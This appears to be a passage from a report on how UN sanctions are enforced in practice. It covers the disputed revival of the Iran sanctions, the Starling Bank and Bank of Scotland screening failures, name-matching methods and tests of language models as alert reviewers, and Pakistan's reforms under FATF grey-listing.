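Some of the restored entries are also out of date or easy to confuse. The British announcement includes Qasem Soleimani, the Revolutionary Guards commander killed by an American drone in January 2020, and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a nuclear scientist assassinated in Iran that November. It also includes a "Ghasem Soleymani", a uranium-mining official whose name is the same as the commander's in Persian, so a bank has to use other details to tell the two men apart.

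Iran Watch (2025), a research project on Iran's weapons programmes, found that the UN's earlier Iran list included dead people and companies that had closed or changed their names, and that the revived list has similar shortcomings. The Swiss entry for Sabalan Company, for example, gives an address on a Tehran highway and describes the name as a cover for a listed missile manufacturer. A cover company from before 2015 may well have a new name. Only the 1737 Committee or the Security Council can correct the UN's entries, and both include Russia and China.

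Russia and China are the clearest cases, besides Iran itself, of states that refuse to recognise the revived sanctions. A UN briefing describes the objectors only as "several relevant Member States". Pakistan and Algeria voted for continued relief, but that is different from refusing to carry out a listing once it returns. Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026) reports that France read out a statement in June 2026 calling on all UN members to apply the sanctions in full. The seven other signatories included Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates' support has practical value because Dubai has long been a centre for Iranian trade.

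### Why banks refuse customers their own government would allow

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to pay Bank Sepah, an Iranian state bank on the revived UN list. China regards the UN entry as void, so a Chinese bank would have trouble using it to justify refusing the payment. But Bank Sepah is also on OFAC's separate SDN List.

If the company pays in dollars, the Chinese bank needs an American bank to handle the payment. Banks outside the United States generally keep their dollars in accounts at New York banks, known as correspondent banks. The Chinese bank would instruct its correspondent to send dollars from its account to the bank that holds Bank Sepah's money. This stage, called clearing, usually runs through one of two American payment systems, the Federal Reserve's Fedwire or the privately owned CHIPS. If the New York bank's software finds Bank Sepah's name, American law requires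 the bank to block the money and report it to OFAC, whether or not the Chinese government recognizes the UN list.

Few international banks can do without dollars. According to the Bank for International Settlements, the dollar was on one side of about 89 percent of foreign-exchange trades in April 2025. CHIPS alone settles nearly $2 trillion in dollar payments a day.

A bank that hides a listed customer from its American correspondent risks prosecution in the United States. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving money through New York for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. The governor of the Bank of France had said the payments complied with French and European rules, but this was no defence because the American charges concerned the dollars that passed through New York.

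The company in Shanghai could pay in yuan instead, without involving an American bank. Ordinary US sanctions would then usually not apply to the payment, but secondary sanctions, which penalise foreigners even if no American takes part in the deal, might. Nabagala's SDN entry carries this risk. A US law of 2010 lets the Treasury order American banks to close or restrict the correspondent accounts of foreign banks that deal with certain listed Iranian banks. The Treasury used this power in July 2012 against Bank of Kunlun, which belongs to China's largest state oil company. The Chinese government objected, but Kunlun lost its access to the American financial system.

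A bank therefore has to weigh the profit from one customer against its whole dollar business. The decision is usually easy, and many banks make it in advance by loading the whole SDN List into their screening software. Their correspondent banks expect this too. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, publishes a standard questionnaire that banks use to vet each other, with a question about which sanctions lists they screen against that names the UN, OFAC, British and EU lists. A bank that leaves the OFAC box blank may have trouble keeping a dollar account, even if no law in its own country mentions the American list.

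European governments have tried to protect their companies from this pressure. After the United States left the JCPOA in 2018, the EU extended its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, to cover the renewed sanctions on Iran. Many large companies with business in the United States left Iran anyway. France, Germany and Britain also set up INSTEX, a company meant to settle trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, in 2020, and its shareholders decided to close it in 2023. Despite these measures, the governments could not compensate a large bank for losing its dollar accounts.

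The threat of losing correspondent accounts in New York is weaker against a bank that has few or none. Kunlun had no American accounts to protect after 2012, and it became a main channel for Chinese payments to Iran. A government can use one such bank for sanctioned trade while its larger banks avoid that trade. The threat is also weak against Russia's two largest banks, Sberbank and VTB, which have been on the SDN List since 2022.

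American pressure could also end if American policy changes. On 17 June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending their war, which began in February, and negotiating over the nuclear programme. If a final agreement took Bank Sepah off the SDN List, a Chinese bank would lose its main reason to refuse the payment, but a bank in Paris would still have to freeze Bank Sepah's money under EU law. In the UN's *Non-proliferation*, a transcript of a Council meeting that July, France said it would consider lifting the UN sanctions only once a robust agreement was in place and being carried out.

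### Expert panels that Russia and China ended

UN sanctions committees have relied on panels of independent experts to investigate breaches. The panels trace front companies and ships, publish their findings and suggest names to add to the sanctions list. Their reports are useful to banks because a UN list entry may be years old, while a report may give the names a smuggling network uses now.

The end of the relief restored the Iran panel in law but not in practice, because the Council had to appoint its members by consensus and could not agree on them (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American draft to renew the panel's mandate. Eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The mandate was due to run out on 26 September (Anadolu, 2026, *Russia, China veto UN Security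 Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). The snapback clause had prevented a veto from stopping the sanctions, but renewing the panel's mandate required an ordinary resolution, which either country could block.

The 1737 Committee has achieved little more. In March 2026 the United States, as Council president, put the Committee's regular 90-day briefing on the Council's programme. By September, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) described the Committee as paralysed. An American ambassador accused Russia and China of trying to "neutralize" it, according to VOA. The ambassador also accused Russia of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, in breach of a revived resolution that Russia considers defunct.

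Russia and China have also tried to keep the subject off the Council's agenda. In July 2026 Russia argued that the Council had stopped considering Iran's nuclear programme in October 2025 and demanded a vote on whether to hold the meeting. It lost by eleven votes to two, with two abstentions. Permanent members can veto the renewal of a panel, but Russia could not block the meeting because the veto does not apply to procedural questions.

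The dispute was no closer to a settlement that autumn. On 1 October the British ambassador told the General Assembly that the UN sanctions "remain fully in force" and bind every member state (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force*, 2026). She acknowledged that the loss of the panel would make the 1737 Committee's work harder. The same day, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reported that the United States wanted a new body to monitor the sanctions. *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), updated on 13 October, still described resolution 2231's status as disputed.

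The UN had already lost the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea for the 1718 Committee, which oversees them. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal on 28 March 2024, while thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. The mandate ended on 30 April, after almost fifteen years. Russia complained that the panel had become a tool of Western governments and wanted the Council to review the sanctions every year.

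Russia also had a more direct reason to want the panel gone. According to Kenyon (2026), in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*, the panel's last report confirmed several Russian breaches of the sanctions in cooperation with North Korea. Kenyon, a critic of both vetoes, adds that the experts had trouble measuring trade between the two countries because Russia stopped publishing its trade data in April 2022.

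In October 2024 eleven states set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. The team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Its second, in October 2025, covered North Korean cyber theft and the IT workers the country sends abroad under false identities.

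The team does not need Russian or Chinese consent to publish, and its members can share intelligence. But all eleven are allies or close partners of the United States, whereas the UN panel included a Russian and a Chinese expert, so governments that distrust Washington can dismiss the team's findings more easily. The 1718 Committee still decides which names to list, and Russia and China can block the listing of any company the team exposes. Even without a listing, a bank in London can act on the reports by treating the companies named in them as high-risk customers.

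A similar team for Iran would have a harder task. Russia and China accept that the Council's sanctions on North Korea exist, so the team monitoring those sanctions can hold them to resolutions they voted for. They do not recognise the sanctions on Iran, so they would reject a report on Iranian breaches from the outset.

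## Starling Bank and Bank of Scotland: how screening works and how it fails

Once a listing binds a bank, the bank depends on its screening software to find the listed person among its customers and payments. British authorities have described two failures in detail. For more than five years, the app-based Starling Bank compared its customers with only 39 of the 3,088 people on a British sanctions list, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises British banks' controls. Bank of Scotland's software failed to recognise a listed man because his name was spelled differently in his passport than on the list.

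### From the list file to the frozen account

Screening begins when the bank, or a supplier it pays, downloads each authority's sanctions list and converts it to the format the screening software uses. The lists arrange the same facts differently (the UN's has four name fields, for example), so a faulty conversion can drop an alias or attach a title to a surname.

Next, the software puts the names from the list and the bank's records into a standard form so that it can compare them. It changes capitals to lowercase, strips accents and punctuation, and converts other alphabets to Latin letters (transliteration). Even the change to lowercase can go wrong, because Turkish has both a dotted and an undotted "i", and a program written for English confuses them.

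Comparing a million customers with 7,000 names would mean checking seven billion pairs. Most systems therefore first select pairs that share something, such as a run of letters or a passport number. This step is called blocking, and *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes it in the system of the data supplier OpenSanctions. The software then gives each remaining pair a similarity score and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold. If blocking drops a pair by mistake, the software never scores it and so raises no alert.

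An analyst then compares the customer's birth date, nationality and documents with the list entry. The analyst closes the alert if the customer is clearly someone else and passes it to a senior investigator if there is doubt. If the match is real, the bank freezes the funds and reports them to the authorities (in Britain, OFSI).

Banks run this process on both customers and payments, but payment screening has to be faster and rely on less information. A bank screens its customers when they open an account and again as the lists change. It usually knows their birth dates and has seen identity documents, and it can run the search overnight. Payment screening checks the names in a payment message while the payment is held. One of those names belongs to another bank's customer, and the screening bank may know only that customer's name and account number.

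### Scoring a spelling

Edit distance is a simple way to compare two spellings. It is the smallest number of letters that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one into the other. Dividing this number by the length of the longer spelling and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score, where 1 means identical. The table applies the formula to the surnames of Hamidah Nabagala and the Al-Qaida bomb maker Ibrahim al-Asiri, and to two common English surnames, with an alert threshold of 0.85.

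| On the list | On the customer's record | Edit distance | Similarity | Alert? | Same name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nabagala | Nabaggala | 1 | 1 − 1/9 = 0.89 | Yes | Yes |
| Nabagala | Nabaggaka | 2 | 1 − 2/9 = 0.78 | No | Yes |
| Asiri | Assiri | 1 | 1 − 1/6 = 0.83 | No | Yes |
| Johnson | Johnston | 1 | 1 − 1/8 = 0.88 | Yes | No |

The software catches "Nabaggala" but misses "Nabaggaka", which differs from the listed surname by an extra "g" and a "k" in place of the "l". If the bank had loaded "Nabaggaka" as an alias, the software would find an exact match. The UN entry includes that alias but grades it as low quality, so a bank that ignores weak aliases would miss it. The Committee's correction in July 2026 happened to help, because it made "Nabaggala" the main surname, which is only one letter away from "Nabaggaka".

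A one-letter difference lowers the score more for short names, because each letter is a larger share of the total. A threshold of 0.75 would catch every variant in the table, but it would also match Karim with Karam, which are different Arabic names. When full names are compared, "Hamidah Nabaggaka" is still two letters from "Hamidah Nabagala", but the longer string raises the similarity to 0.88, enough for an alert. It also raises the score of any other Hamidah with a vaguely similar surname.

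Edit distance works badly when the words in a name are reordered, since "Nabagala Hamidah" looks almost nothing like "Hamidah Nabagala" letter by letter. Commercial products therefore often compare names word by word, and some also match words that sound alike. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested a word-based method on 1,200 invented customers modelled on people on the British and EU lists. With a threshold of 85 out of 100, the method found every customer who used the exact listed name, a listed alias or a different word order, and 99 percent of those whose names contained typing errors.

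The first search found only 69 percent of the customers whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman", compared with 90.5 percent for Cyrillic names in Turkish spelling. A second search, which used a language model to turn each name into numbers and compared the numbers, raised these figures to 74 and 96 percent. The result for Arabic names is worrying because such names are common on the 1267 Committee's list, but a bank in another country would face other spellings and might do better or worse.

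### Why nearly every alert is false

Listed people are so rare that even a very low error rate produces far more false alerts than true ones. Suppose a bank has a million customers, two of whom are on a sanctions list, and its software finds both but wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the others. That produces about 5,000 false alerts and two true ones, so 99.96 percent of the alerts are false. If better software wrongly flagged only 0.05 percent, there would still be about 500 false alerts, or 99.6 percent of the total.

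When Starling screened its 3.5 million active customers again in February 2023, with the fault corrected, it got about 48,000 alerts, or 14 for every thousand customers. Its review of almost four million past payments, mostly from the same years, produced 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments.

True matches are rare across the industry. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that 95 percent of the British firms with automated or repeated screening had found no true matches among their customers since 2022, and 98 percent had found none among their payments. Most of these firms probably have no listed customers, but a firm whose software had stopped working would report the same result.

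Analysts who see thousands of false alerts may expect the next one to be false too. A bank can reduce their workload by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more variant spellings. It can also push them to work faster. At one wholesale bank, the FCA found that analysts under pressure to meet targets had skipped the required escalation steps, and the bank paid salaries to crew on ships linked to listed people. Slow reviews are risky too, because a listed customer may move money while an alert waits. About 44 percent of firms closed name alerts within a working day on average, but over a quarter took three to five days.

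### Starling: 39 names out of 3,088

Starling grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. Its written policy was to screen against the British, EU, UN and US lists, but from 20 July 2017 a setting in its software meant that it compared individual customers only with listed people who had British citizenship or residence. Anyone else on the list could have opened an account under the exact name the government had published.

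In January 2023 Starling's compliance staff reviewed the system and found that it had not produced a single sanctions alert for an individual customer since 1 July 2022. A bank of that size should have noticed the lack of alerts within days, but its managers received no regular figures on them. Starling also had no record of testing the system, either when it introduced the software or later, though entering the name of one foreigner on the sanctions list would have exposed the fault.

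Some people at Starling seem to have known about the restriction almost two years before their colleagues reported it as a fault. In March 2021, the FCA wrote to Starling that the bank was checking customers only against listed people with known links to the United Kingdom and had given little reason for accepting the risk. The FCA nevertheless describes the setting as a misconfiguration, which suggests that nobody intended it. In February 2022, as Britain expanded its sanctions on Russia, the FCA reminded thousands of firms, including Starling, to screen against the latest list, but the fault lasted another eleven months.

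The January review found other weaknesses:

- Starling checked existing customers only once every 14 days, an interval left over from when it was a much smaller bank.
- It screened new customers only after it had opened their accounts.
- It did not screen all its international payments.
- For the payments it did screen, it used a tool designed for customer records.

The 14-day interval between checks could by itself delay screening even when a government acted quickly. Britain added Nabagala to its list one day after the UN did, but a bank that had just completed its check would not have searched for her for another two weeks.

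Starling corrected the setting on 10 February 2023 and moved to daily checks. It found that at least one listed person had opened an account between December 2019 and November 2023. The payment review, completed in September 2024, also found possible breaches, which Starling reported to the authorities.

On 27 September 2024 the FCA fined Starling £28,959,426, after a 30 percent discount for settling early. The fine also covers Starling's breach of a September 2021 agreement to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers while it improved its controls. It opened 54,359 such accounts after making the agreement. Starling Bank (2024) accepted the findings and apologised.

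The software skipped names on the British list that had no British link, including those that came from the UN. UN-listed people could therefore have become customers, but the FCA does not report that any did. It mentions one listed customer but does not state which sanctions regime applied.

### Bank of Scotland: one man, two spellings

On 6 February 2023, a British citizen whom the United Kingdom had sanctioned in December 2020 opened an account at Halifax, part of Bank of Scotland. Greenberg Traurig's *UK's OFSI Imposes Penalty on Bank of Scotland for Russia Sanctions Violations* identifies him as Ovsyannikov, a former Russian politician. According to OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), his British passport spelled his first name with one letter changed and one added, spelled his surname with one letter changed, and omitted his middle name.

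OFSI's description fits "Dmitry Ovsyannikov" on the list and "Dmitrii Ovsiannikov" in the passport, though OFSI did not print the two spellings. Both are ordinary ways of writing the same Russian name in Latin letters. They differ by three letters over 19 characters, which gives a similarity of 0.84, just below the threshold in the earlier example. The missing middle name would lower the score further if the software compared the names as whole strings. OFSI did not disclose which method or threshold the bank used.

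A different check flagged him on 7 February, one day after he opened the account. Banks also screen for politically exposed persons (PEPs), people in public office and those close to them, who carry a higher risk of corruption. Lloyds Banking Group, which owns Bank of Scotland, used a commercial list for this purpose, and it included the spelling in his passport. The group did not use a commercial list for sanctions screening, so that system lacked the spelling that would have identified him.

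Staff began to review the PEP alert on 20 February. The reviewer found that the customer had been under sanctions but wrongly concluded that both the EU and Britain had removed him, when only the EU had. The bank's instructions did not tell PEP reviewers to send every possible sanctions link to the specialist team. Over the next four days the account received £75,000 of the £76,000 paid into it in total. The bank blocked the account on 24 February, after investigating a related one.

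The spelling made the breach possible, but most of the money arrived after a member of staff had identified the customer. The bank's later mistake came from the same differences between lists that complicated the removal of al-Nusrah Front.

OFSI fined Bank of Scotland £160,000 on 10 November 2025, half of what it would have charged if the bank had not reported the breach itself. According to K&L Gates' *OFSI Fines the Bank of Scotland for Sanctions Breach* (2026), OFSI published the penalty on 26 January 2026. Strict liability has applied to such civil penalties since 2022, so OFSI did not have to show, as a criminal prosecutor would, that the bank knew or had reason to suspect it was dealing with a listed person.

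Britain had listed Ovsyannikov under its autonomous sanctions on Russia, which has a veto in the Security Council. The case did not involve a UN listing, but a bank that cannot match two spellings of a Russian name is likely to have the same trouble with Arabic names on the UN list.

| | Starling Bank | Bank of Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | Data intake: the software skipped most of the list | Matching: the software did not link two spellings |
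| Period | July 2017 to January 2023 | 6 to 24 February 2023 |
| Listed people affected | 3,049 of 3,088 | One |
| UN names | Among those skipped; no UN-listed customer reported | None |
| Penalty | £28,959,426 from the FCA, partly for other failings | £160,000 from OFSI |
| Test that would have shown the fault | Any listed foreigner's exact name | Common alternative spellings |

The FCA traces Starling's fault to a setting that affected matching, but the effect was the same as if the bank had never loaded the other 3,049 names. Better name matching could not have helped, because the software never compared those names with customers' names. An intake failure like this exposes a bank to almost everyone on the list, but a simple test can find it. Matching failures affect fewer people and are harder to rule out, because nobody can list every spelling in advance.

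The two penalties were set on different bases, so they do not measure how serious each fault was. The FCA punishes weak controls and based Starling's fine on revenue of £1.1 billion over four years. Because OFSI penalises specific breaches, the most it could fine Bank of Scotland for payments worth £77,383 was £1 million.

### What the FCA's tests found

The FCA has assessed the sanctions controls of more than 150 firms since February 2022 and tested the screening software directly at some of them. When the test used names exactly as they appear on the British list, 90 percent of the alerts identified the right person or organisation. With slightly altered names, 75 percent did. These percentages cover only the alerts the software raised, so they do not show how many test names raised no alert.

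The most useful results show which kinds of names the systems missed. Some systems excluded one-word names, or names containing digits, by default. Others had a character limit and dropped longer names without an alert. When the software treated titles and honorifics as part of the name, they lowered the match score below the threshold.

A system that excludes one-word names would discard Nabagala's alias on the UN and EU lists, "Nabaggaka", but keep the one on the British list, "Hamidah Nabaggaka". Two banks with identical software could therefore get different results for the same customer, depending on which list they had loaded.

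The banks' own records also caused failures. The FCA found that some birth dates were missing or incomplete, and that staff had entered placeholders for others. An analyst comparing these records with the sanctions list could dismiss a real match.

The European Banking Authority issued two sets of guidelines on sanctions controls in November 2024, and both have applied since the end of 2025. One set covers screening by payment firms and crypto companies. Under it, firms should choose their settings according to their own exposure to sanctions, test whether the system works, and remain responsible for any screening they outsource. The guidelines cover EU and national sanctions, so they apply to a UN name once the EU or a member state has adopted it.

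### Bought lists and the single British list

Many banks buy their list data, matching software or both. A supplier can add spellings, correct formatting, and identify companies owned by listed people, which the official files often leave out. OFSI does not require banks to buy a commercial list, but in the Bank of Scotland case it treated the lack of one as an aggravating factor, together with the bank's failure to use the information it already had. It expects firms with greater exposure to sanctions either to buy better data or to improve the official list themselves.

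When banks buy their sanctions lists, an error in the supplier's file reaches every bank that loads it. The FCA found mistakes and omissions in suppliers' lists, as well as late updates. Several firms had to ask their supplier why a test name had raised no alert. Steptoe's *FCA publishes findings of its assessment of UK financial services firms' sanctions* recounts that the regulator had seen the same dependence on suppliers in 2023, when some firms did not know how their tools were set or when their lists had last changed. Starling's missing alerts show why a bank needs to run its own tests even if its supplier also does.

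Until 28 January 2026, Britain published two overlapping lists, the foreign ministry's UK Sanctions List and OFSI's list of people subject to asset freezes. The overlap was one source of confusion, and firms complained that checking both lists duplicated their work. The government now updates only the UK Sanctions List, according to its *Moving to a single list for UK sanctions designations, 28 January 2026*.

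The change also created new ways for screening to fail. OFSI's old file remains available for reference, so a program that still reads it would run without an error but miss every later listing, including Nabagala's. New listings no longer receive an "OFSI Group ID", the number many systems used to recognise people whose assets were frozen, so a bank that still relies on it would miss anyone listed since the change. The remaining list also covers people who face only travel, trade or transport restrictions, so banks need to filter it by type of sanction, and an error in that filter could repeat Starling's fault.

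### Instant payments in the EU

An instant euro transfer must reach the recipient within ten seconds, at any hour. No analyst can review an alert in that time, so banks used to reject the payments their software flagged. Most of those payments involved nobody on a list. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) ended this practice for the EU's own asset freezes. Since 9 January 2025, each bank that offers instant transfers has had to check its own customers at least once a day, and again immediately after any change to the EU's measures. Neither bank may check the payer or the recipient against those measures during a payment.

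The reasoning is that both people in a transfer are customers of some bank, so if every bank knows its own customers, a second check on each payment adds little. Customer records also contain better information than a payment message, and the bank can investigate an alert without a ten-second limit. But if one bank's customer screening has a fault like Starling's, the bank at the other end no longer provides a second chance to catch a listed person. Delays in the EU's data file also weaken the daily check.

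The ban covers only the EU's own freezes, so a bank may still check instant payments against national lists, the SDN List or a UN listing that the EU has not yet adopted. During the nine days between Nabagala's UN listing and the EU regulation, a bank could search instant payments for her name. Once the regulation took effect, it had to rely on customer checks for the EU freeze. A bank that keeps screening instant payments against the SDN List will still get many of the false alerts that the EU wanted to remove.

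Banks now report how many instant and other transfers they reject because of EU freezes, with figures going back to October 2022. The European Commission has until October 2028 to assess whether the new method works. Member states must set the maximum fine for a bank that neglects the customer checks at no less than 10 percent of its annual turnover.

### Language models as matchers and reviewers

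Large language models can use context that a spelling score ignores. Smith and colleagues tested several on pairs of records that OpenSanctions' analysts had already judged to be matches or non-matches. They rated each system by its F1 score, which combines the share of true matches it finds with the share of its claimed matches that are correct. OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher scored 91.3 percent and the best language model 99.0 percent. A smaller model that a bank could run on its own computers scored 98.2 percent.

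The rule-based matcher found over 99 percent of the true matches, but about 16 percent of the pairs it joined were different people or organisations. It gave a score of 0.98 out of 1 to a pair of men named Khalid Mehmood, both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. An analyst would quickly notice that their identity numbers and fathers' names differ. The language models made fewer such errors but had more trouble when the two names were in different scripts.

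These scores come from a collection in which 77 percent of the pairs are true matches, while at a bank almost none are. If a model wrongly accepted 1 percent of false pairs, 50 of the 5,000 false alerts in the earlier example would remain, along with the two true ones. That would save the bank much work, but about 96 percent of the remaining alerts would be false, and people would still have to review them.

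Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, instead tested language models on the analyst's job of reviewing alerts. Turkish rules require banks to keep their main systems in the country, so he chose three open-weight models, which a bank can run itself. Each model received a written policy, the customer's details and the list entry, and had to close the alert or pass it on. The policy allowed a model to close an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was not the person on the list.

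For comparison, a simple rule closed an alert only if the customer's birth date conflicted with every date on the list. It sent 24.4 innocent customers per thousand screened to a senior investigator, while the models sent between 0.6 and 16.9. But the rule closed no listed person's alert, while the models closed the alerts of 1.6 to 2.2 percent of listed people. These last figures exclude 21 invented listed customers because Huyut found, after the first results, that a programming error had given them the wrong kind of birth date. With those customers included, the rule missed 1.8 percent of listed people and the models missed 1.5 to 2.2 percent.

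The three models failed in different ways. One treated small date differences as conflicts, contrary to the policy it was given. Another took typing errors and changes of word order for different names. The third closed alerts that, by its own explanation, it should have passed on. Huyut concludes that banks should use such models only after a fixed check on dates, and should refer every doubt about a name to a person. These were not the strongest models available in late 2026, so a bank able to use a better one might see fewer errors.

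The date check also depends on the list being right. Before the Committee corrected Nabagala's birth date, the rule would have cleared a customer with the birth date now listed for her. From July 2027, EU law will also require meaningful human intervention when a bank uses an AI system to decide whether to accept or keep a customer.

Better reviewers, human or machine, cannot catch a listed person if the software never raises an alert. In Huyut's test, the ordinary name search missed 83 of the 1,200 listed customers, so the models never reviewed them. The models wrongly closed the alerts for between 17 and 25 of the rest.

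## Pakistan and the FATF grey list: uneven capacity and outside pressure

Good screening software is of limited use if a country's government is slow to give UN listings legal force or never checks whether banks apply them. In June 2018 the FATF put Pakistan on its "grey list", a public list of countries with serious weaknesses in their controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. One reason was that Pakistan did not reliably freeze the assets of UN-listed people and groups. Pakistan stayed on the list until October 2022 and rewrote much of its sanctions law during that time.

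### From the government's order to the bank

Pakistan issues a new order for each change to the UN list, under the 1948 act it used for Hamidah Nabagala. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' order of 27 March 2026 for the ISIL financier al-Jaburi, *Individuals & Entities Associated with ISIL (Dae'sh) and Al-Qaida* (2026), gives the total so far as 425, and Nabagala's order, four days later, gives it as 429. Officials seem to work from a template, because Nabagala's order is dated "Friday, March 31, 2026", which was a Tuesday, and repeats the UN press-release number from al-Jaburi's order. Neither error affects the freeze, but reusing text from earlier orders could one day carry over a name or birth date.

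In 2019, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued guidelines that set out the next steps. The ministry issues the order on the day the UN announces a change, and sends it electronically and by post to a named official in each federal and provincial department concerned. The State Bank of Pakistan, the central bank, and the other financial regulators must require their firms to freeze a listed person's funds "without delay" once they receive the order. The guidelines interpret this as within 24 hours. The regulators send the ministry monthly compliance reports.

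In practice, the order usually appears a day after the UN's change, even at weekends and on public holidays, according to the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering's *2nd Follow-Up Report Mutual Evaluation of Pakistan* (2021). The group is the regional body that assesses Pakistan against the FATF's standards. Time zones account for part of the delay. Islamabad is nine hours ahead of New York in late March, so a decision the Committee takes after 3 p.m. falls on the next day in Pakistan. A bank that used its full 24 hours could freeze an account two days after the UN listing without breaking the Pakistani rules.

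If every detail in the order matches a customer, the bank freezes the account at once. If only some details match, the bank places a temporary freeze and tells its regulator, which refers the case to the interior ministry. The ministry then has five working days to identify the customer through the police and security agencies. In Britain the bank's own analysts would decide. The Pakistani procedure uses information that banks lack, and it might have caught Nabagala before the UN corrected her birth date, since her name alone would have been a partial match. But an innocent customer who shares a listed person's name can lose access to an account for a week. If banks referred every partial match, the ministry would also have to handle the thousands of false alerts that a large bank's software produces.

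The freeze also covers land, buildings and vehicles. Land registries block the sale of a listed person's property, and the provincial home departments seize it, so enforcing a UN listing in Pakistan depends on provincial officials as well as banks. The foreign secretary wrote in the guidelines that the provincial governments in particular had felt the need for a more detailed legal framework.

### What the evaluators found

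FATF assessments work by peer review. Officials from several countries visit, read the laws and interview authorities and firms, and the other members then debate and adopt their report. The experts for the 2021 review of Pakistan came from Canada, China, France, the Maldives, New Zealand and Spain, and APG staff supported them. Reports rate a country's laws against 40 Recommendations, from non-compliant to compliant, and its results against eleven outcomes, from low to high effectiveness.

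Evaluators visited Pakistan in October 2018, and the APG published their report a year later. FATF's *Pakistan's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2019) rates the country only partially compliant with Recommendation 6, on terrorist asset freezes, and Recommendation 7, on asset freezes related to weapons of mass destruction. It rates Pakistan's effectiveness as low on ten of the eleven outcomes, including the two that cover these freezes.

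The orders told "all concerned" to act "as appropriate" but did not define who was concerned, so a company or private citizen could argue that the freeze did not apply to them. The orders also came late. Pakistan Post, which offered banking and insurance, and the state savings agency had no enforceable duty to withhold money from listed people. The evaluators also found gaps in the procedure for releasing funds frozen by mistake.

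Pakistan's Press Information Department (2019) responded that the report stopped at October 2018 and left out considerable progress since then. The complaint had some force, because in March 2019, seven months before the report came out, Pakistan had issued a general order that imposed the freeze on "any person", defined to include every company, office and individual. From August 2019, the orders for individual listings also referred to "all persons".

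Most of the remaining changes came in 2020. In July Pakistan made it a crime to disobey a UN sanctions order, punishable by up to ten years in prison for individuals and fines of up to 50 million rupees (about $300,000) for companies. It also gave legal protection to anyone who freezes assets in good faith. In September it put the state savings agency under a supervisor. Pakistan Post handed its banking business to a commercial bank, HBL. Parliament and the ministries had reason to hurry because the APG's next review counted only measures in place by 1 October 2020.

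The APG then raised Pakistan's rating on both Recommendations to "largely compliant", though it found smaller gaps. Pakistan's order on the Taliban banned "donations" to listed people, a word that might not cover payment for goods or services. The order also did not clearly apply to companies that the Taliban owned but the UN had not listed. Lawyers and notaries had no detailed rules. The guidance on weapons-related sanctions covered how a person could seek delisting but not what banks should do after a delisting.

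Entries on Pakistan's own terrorist list, which it keeps under resolution 1373, often lack aliases and birth dates but give the person's national identity card number, which is linked to a photograph and fingerprints in a government database. Banks can subscribe to that database, so they can tell apart two people with the same name more reliably than they can with many UN entries.

### The action plan

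The grey-listing came before the evaluation. The United States and several European governments had proposed it early in 2018, and the FATF's *Improving Global AML/CFT Compliance* (2018) set out Pakistan's action plan that June. Three of the plan's ten headings concerned sanctions. Pakistan had to show that it was freezing the assets of all designated terrorists and cutting off their fundraising. It had to punish breaches, with federal and provincial authorities working together. It also had to take away the resources of facilities and services that listed people owned or controlled. The plan required Pakistan to demonstrate results, so new laws alone would not have been enough.

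Pakistan missed deadlines in January and May 2019, and the FATF warned it to finish its action plan by October or face further steps, according to SATP's *FATF tells Pakistan to complete action plan by October* (2019). Two years later, the FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2021) reported that Pakistan had completed 26 of the plan's 27 items. By then the FATF accepted that Pakistan was using asset freezes effectively against terrorists and that its courts were imposing adequate sentences for terrorist financing.

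The last item required Pakistan to investigate and prosecute senior leaders of UN-listed groups. The FATF's statement named no one, but a news-agency report, Rediff's *FATF retains Pak in 'grey list'; asks it to prosecute Azhar, Saeed* (2021), identified two of them as Hafiz Saeed, founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Tayyiba, and Masood Azhar, founder of Jaish-e-Mohammed. A UN listing does not require prosecution, so the FATF was asking for more than the Security Council does. Freezing a leader's bank account achieves little if his organisation can still collect cash, but prosecutors can also charge the people who collect it.

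In June 2021 the FATF gave Pakistan a second plan, based on the 2019 evaluation and mostly about money laundering. Pakistan finished it ahead of schedule. Dawn's *Pakistan moves closer to removal from 'grey list'* (2022) reported in June 2022 that the FATF considered all 34 items of the two plans complete and would send a team to check. The FATF took Pakistan off the list that October (FATF, 2022).

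The table shows the published ratings across three follow-up reviews, starting with FATF's *Pakistan's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2020) and ending with a FATF page of the same title (2022).

| Review | Recommendation 6 | Recommendation 7 | Recommendations rated compliant or largely compliant | Effectiveness of sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
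| October 2019 | Partially compliant | Partially compliant | 10 of 40 | Low |
| February 2020 | Partially compliant | Partially compliant | 11 of 40 | No new rating |
| May 2021 | Largely compliant | Largely compliant | 31 of 40 | No new rating |
| 2022 | Largely compliant | Largely compliant | 38 of 40 | No new rating |

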